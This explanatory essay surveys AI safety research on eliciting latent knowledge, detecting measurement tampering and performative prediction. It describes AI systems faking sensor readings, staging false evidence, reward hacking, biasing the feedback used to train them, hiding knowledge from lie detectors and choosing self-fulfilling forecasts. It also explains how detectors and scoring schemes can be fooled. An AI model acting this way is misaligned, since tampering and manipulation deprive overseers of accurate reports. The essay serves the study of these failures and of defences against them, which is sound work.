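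The developer could also inspect the vault afterwards, perhaps with an experiment designed by a second AI system. But the tampering might also affect the inspection, and the second system might stage evidence of tampering where there was none. The developer could try to distinguish real tampering from staged evidence by flagging only cases where a short series of actions reveals a problem. In ARC's counterexample, tampering that lasts 10N + 100 steps takes N steps to expose. Tampering that lasts 200 steps therefore takes 10 steps to expose, while tampering that lasts 3,100 steps takes 300. If staging false evidence takes 200 steps, the 3,100-step tampering would look safer than an untouched vault.

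A more ambitious proposal is to predict the readings of sensors that do not exist. During training, the developer installs randomly chosen sensors and trains a model to predict each one's reading from a description of the sensor. Later, the developer can ask what a camera behind the screen would show, even if no camera is there. If this worked, the training objective would cover far more than anyone had measured.

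In ARC's main counterexample, every sensor described in the training data is real. If the model can tell which sensors exist, a description of a missing one is evidence that something odd has happened to the data. The model might then predict static or an invented reading, and no training example would penalise it. A correct prediction can also be unhelpful. If the system tampers with every camera it finds, a camera behind the screen would have shown a fake picture too.

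A reader of the post suggested editing the training data. A developer could record sound from a microphone, have a robot arm damage it, replace it with an identical one, and join the two recordings. The training target would be what an undamaged microphone would have recorded. Predicting silence after the damage would increase the loss, so training would push the model toward predicting readings from intact sensors. But developers can only make such recordings for tampering they know how to stage, so they would still be relying on the model to generalize to unfamiliar tampering.

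The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also offered prizes for solutions to ELK and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to each main family of ideas. One idea was to reward reporters that give different answers in situations with identical footage, since a human simulator gives the same answer in all of them. But a reporter could also earn this reward by choosing at random among the situations that a person would consider possible.

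### Asking why the sensors agree

ARC later tried a different approach, which *Finding gliders in the game of life* (Christiano, 2022) explains with a simple simulated world. Two sensors, A and B, each fire 0.1% of the time. If they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A about 0.0001% of the time. This actually happens 0.01% of the time, a hundred times as often, because small moving patterns called gliders travel from A to B. Once researchers have found this explanation inside a model of the world, they can check whether it applies to a new case, and flag the case if both sensors fired for some other reason.

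In the vault, the camera and the scale usually agree because there is a diamond. If they agree because someone has hacked both, the usual explanation does not apply, and one can notice this without understanding the hack. The difficulty is that the method may also raise false alarms, such as flagging a real glider because it formed in an unusual way. In the worst case it flags everything, because every new case has some rare feature, and one can always write an explanation of the training data that excludes cases with that feature. Christiano presents these as unsolved problems.

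### Experiments on detecting tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the vault problem into a test for real language models. Each of its four datasets has a trusted part, in which the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, in which the measurements are sometimes all positive even though the true outcome is negative. A detector isn't given the true answers for the untrusted part, and its score is the AUC for telling real successes from fake ones.

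| Dataset | Target | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault | A diamond object is still in a list after some computer code has run | The list's shine, hardness and printed description | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Stories | An AI system in a story reaches its profit target | What three checks by an auditor would find, according to GPT-4 | The best technique was well above the baselines but far from perfect |
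| Edited texts | A text meets a certain condition | Three properties of the text after editing | The best technique beat the baselines but was not close to the ceiling |
| Programs | A program is correct | Results of 5 to 10 test cases | No technique did much better than the baselines |

In the vault dataset, for example, the code might remove the diamond and rewrite the printing function so that it always prints "Diamond". Fakes made up a fifth of the apparent successes in the untrusted training data.

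The technique that did best on the stories and edited texts uses cases where the measurements disagree. When tampering fools two sensors but not the third, the disagreement reveals the tampering. Roger and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal states to recognise such cases, hoping that the same signs would appear when tampering fooled every sensor. The technique needs examples of tampering that fooled only some of the sensors, and a system that tampers only when it will fully succeed would provide none.

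The researchers wrote the tampering themselves, so the benchmark does not show how well these detectors would work against a model that had learned to tamper. The paper is also inconsistent about how close the best techniques came to the ceiling on the vault data, which was the easiest and least realistic test.

Later work is closer to the behaviour of real models. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines parts of eleven public datasets, with 92,761 rows in total, to test whether language models can detect reward hacking, including reward tampering. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) studies language models that bias the human feedback used to train them, and its detector identified the prompts that trigger this with an AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a model's internal states to identify the answer it recognises as correct, even if it gives another. The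 paper warns that a model trained to hide this recognition can defeat the test, so the test's results should also be kept out of training.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested something close to a hypothetical sensor in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. They labeled each training example with a description of the evaluator who judged it, including the evaluator's flaws, and after training they asked the model to respond as if to an ideal evaluator. In one experiment, a model checked a user's sums. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong sum and s points for approving it, where s varied from 0.5 to 1.5. The prompt described how easily the evaluator was swayed. When the researchers described an evaluator who could not be swayed, the model was right 73.8% of the time, compared with 51.5% for a model trained without the descriptions. These are averages over nine runs, and the method failed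 in three of them.

In the other experiment, a model was trained on politically slanted articles labelled with their slant and then asked for unbiased ones. Its responses were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without labels. However, the model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels only reduced the loss of even-handedness.

Neither experiment reproduces the hard part of ELK, which is that nobody can provide examples from an evaluator who detects every fake in the vault. In the experiments, whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong sum already earned more than approving it, so the model had seen evaluators who favoured the truth and only had to extend that pattern slightly.

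### When a forecast changes the outcome

Even with sensors that nobody can fake, a model may still affect the outcome itself. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. A bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, for instance, which makes default more likely. In ordinary training, cases come from a fixed distribution. In performative prediction, the distribution D(θ) depends on the parameters θ of the deployed model, so the expected loss is

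E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Because θ appears twice, a model can reduce its loss by fitting the outcomes better or by making them easier to predict.

Suppose a newspaper publishes a model's estimate of the chance that a bank will suffer a run. If it publishes 0.05, depositors stay calm and the true probability is 0.05. If it publishes 0.6, many withdraw their money and the true probability is 0.6. Both forecasts are accurate, but their expected Brier scores are 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Lower is better, so a predictor that optimizes its expected score will output 0.05, which is also the better outcome for depositors.

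Now suppose the event is a hospital's fundraising appeal reaching its target, and donors give only if they expect it to succeed. With the same numbers, the predictor again announces 0.05, and the appeal will probably fail. The Brier score favours whichever outcome is easier to predict, whether or not people want it.

The best-scoring forecast may not even be accurate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which announcing a probability p makes the true probability of a bank run

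p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The honest forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%, where the announced probability of a run equals the true one. But the predictor gets its best expected Brier score by announcing 100%, which causes a panic and makes the true probability 94.6%, slightly less than announced. The expected penalty is then 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10% or 90%.

A proper scoring rule therefore guarantees honesty only if the forecast does not affect the event. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the error of the best-scoring forecast is limited by how strongly forecasts influence the outcome, so it is small for weather forecasts, which barely affect the weather. For yes-or-no events with limited influence, a developer can design scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to an honest one as desired. This is impossible in general for events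 with more than two outcomes. And when 0.05 and 0.6 would both be honest forecasts, honesty does not determine which one to announce.

### What ordinary retraining does

Many developers release a model, collect the outcomes and retrain as if the model's predictions did not affect them, rather than searching directly for the best score after deployment. Suppose that an event has a probability of 0.6 + 0.2p when the model predicts p. If the first model predicts 0.70, the true probability is 0.74. The next model predicts 0.74, which raises the true probability to 0.748, and the forecasts settle at 0.75, where they are accurate. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable. The forecast with the best Brier score would be 0.83, although the true probability would then be only 0.77.

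Retraining can thus lead to honest forecasts where direct optimisation would not. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if the loss function is suitably curved and the outcomes are not too sensitive to the model, but it may never settle otherwise. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes variants that help, such as limiting how much the model changes each time. Retraining also gives the developer no control over which stable forecast the model reaches. In the three-forecast bank example, a first forecast just below 60% leads to 10%, and one just above leads to 90%.

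Training on old data creates no direct incentive to influence events. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out that a language model's own forecasts never affected the historical text it learned from, so training neither rewards nor penalises the model for considering its influence. They worry about how such a model will behave when it forecasts a future in which people read its output. It might choose a self-fulfilling forecast, and it might favour forecasts that lead to highly predictable worlds because those are easiest to get right, even if those worlds are bad for people.

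### Scoring only forecasts that nobody read

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a "counterfactual oracle", a question-answering system whose reward depends only on answers that nobody sees. For a small random share of questions, an automatic system hides the answer, waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. For all other questions, people read the answer and the reward is zero, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing them. It therefore does best by stating what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer.

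They tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 if the published forecast was 6. An accurate published forecast would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

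This makes the method better suited to warnings than to planning. People who ask whether a bridge will collapse want to know what will happen if nobody acts on the answer. But such a prediction would mislead an investor who needs to know a company's actual profit.

Hiding answers also has practical drawbacks. If the system hides 1% of them, a developer needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers, and people must do without the hidden answers, even in an emergency. To learn whether a treatment works, someone must test it in the hidden cases. People also can't put a hidden question to a second oracle, because the first would then predict a world influenced by the second one's answer.

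*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version that hides answers only inside the system's model of the world, so people do not have to give up real answers. The forecasts then depend on how well that model represents a world without those forecasts. The main weakness of the original design is its automatic scoring, which Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the oracle cannot manipulate. If the scoring relies on camera footage that someone can fake, the design has the same problem as the vault. Recursive forecasting depends on a trustworthy final outcome for the same reason.

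### Asking about a world without the forecast

Hubinger and colleagues consider getting a similar result from a predictive model by conditioning, which means giving the model observations and asking what would follow from them. A developer could describe a world in which nobody reads the model's forecasts and ask what happens there. This does not require a new reward, but the model must handle hypothetical situations well.

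The model may also draw unwanted conclusions from the description. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so if the description says they did, the model might conclude that something has gone badly wrong, such as a hostile AI system taking control. A better description would have people commit in advance to ignoring the forecast if a random number generator produces a certain unlikely number. Even then, the model might find it more likely that someone rigged the generator than that the number came up by chance.

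An AI system's forecast can still affect the world if people read a second system's prediction of what the first would have output. Hubinger and colleagues therefore conclude that developers would probably have to ask about worlds with no powerful AI. Such worlds become less like the real one as AI spreads, and an investor would have little use for a forecast of the economy without AI.

They also consider asking the model only about the past, which a forecast cannot change. Turtel and colleagues' training on resolved events fits this approach. The model then cannot influence its training labels, but the developer still has to decide what to do when people read its forecasts of the future.

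### Training without feedback from deployment

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Bengio's AI safety organisation LawZero, proposes removing a predictor's incentive to influence outcomes by restricting how it is trained. A predictor is "disinterested", in the paper's terms, if it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. To achieve this, developers train it only to explain a fixed set of data. They never use what happened after they released a model's predictions to reward it or to choose between models or saved versions. Later outcomes may enter the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations.

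The data also separate facts from claims. "The camera showed a diamond" is entered as an observation, but a guard's statement that the diamond is safe is entered as "the guard said that the diamond is safe". The model then has to estimate whether the claim is true, treating its truth as one possible explanation of why the guard made it. This is meant to let developers ask about the diamond itself, not just about what a person would say.

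For performative forecasts, the predictor estimates what would follow from each possible announcement. In the hospital example, it would report that announcing 0.05 leads to a probability of 0.05 and announcing 0.6 leads to 0.6. Separate code then selects an announcement using rules that people can inspect, and could choose 0.6 because people want the appeal to succeed. If no accurate announcement exists, the code can choose the one with the smallest gap between the announced and resulting probabilities. Someone still has to decide which outcome is better, but that choice is no longer a side effect of the scoring rule.

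Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose coordinated errors would cause serious harm despite a safety check on its outputs:

probability ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training favours some predictors over others. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a million is dangerous and training can multiply this by at most 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most 0.1%. The paper does not measure R or C. It argues that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which are rare by chance, and that C is small because training contains no signal that rewards harmful consequences.

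The argument for a small C is the weaker one. A training process can favour a harmful pattern by accident, without any signal that rewards it, and the training rules alone cannot rule this out. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully solved ELK, because a model could hold beliefs that never appear in its stated explanations. The guarantee does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or several predictors that influence one another. The paper sets out requirements for separating facts from claims but gives no finished method.

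The restriction on feedback would also prevent the shopping company from using returns and later ratings to reward the chatbot, because they are consequences of the chatbot's own advice. The company could record these outcomes, together with the advice each customer received, and train a separate predictor on them in a later run. It would then need separate code to choose the advice using the predictor's estimates, and the paper's guarantee does not cover the safety of that larger system.
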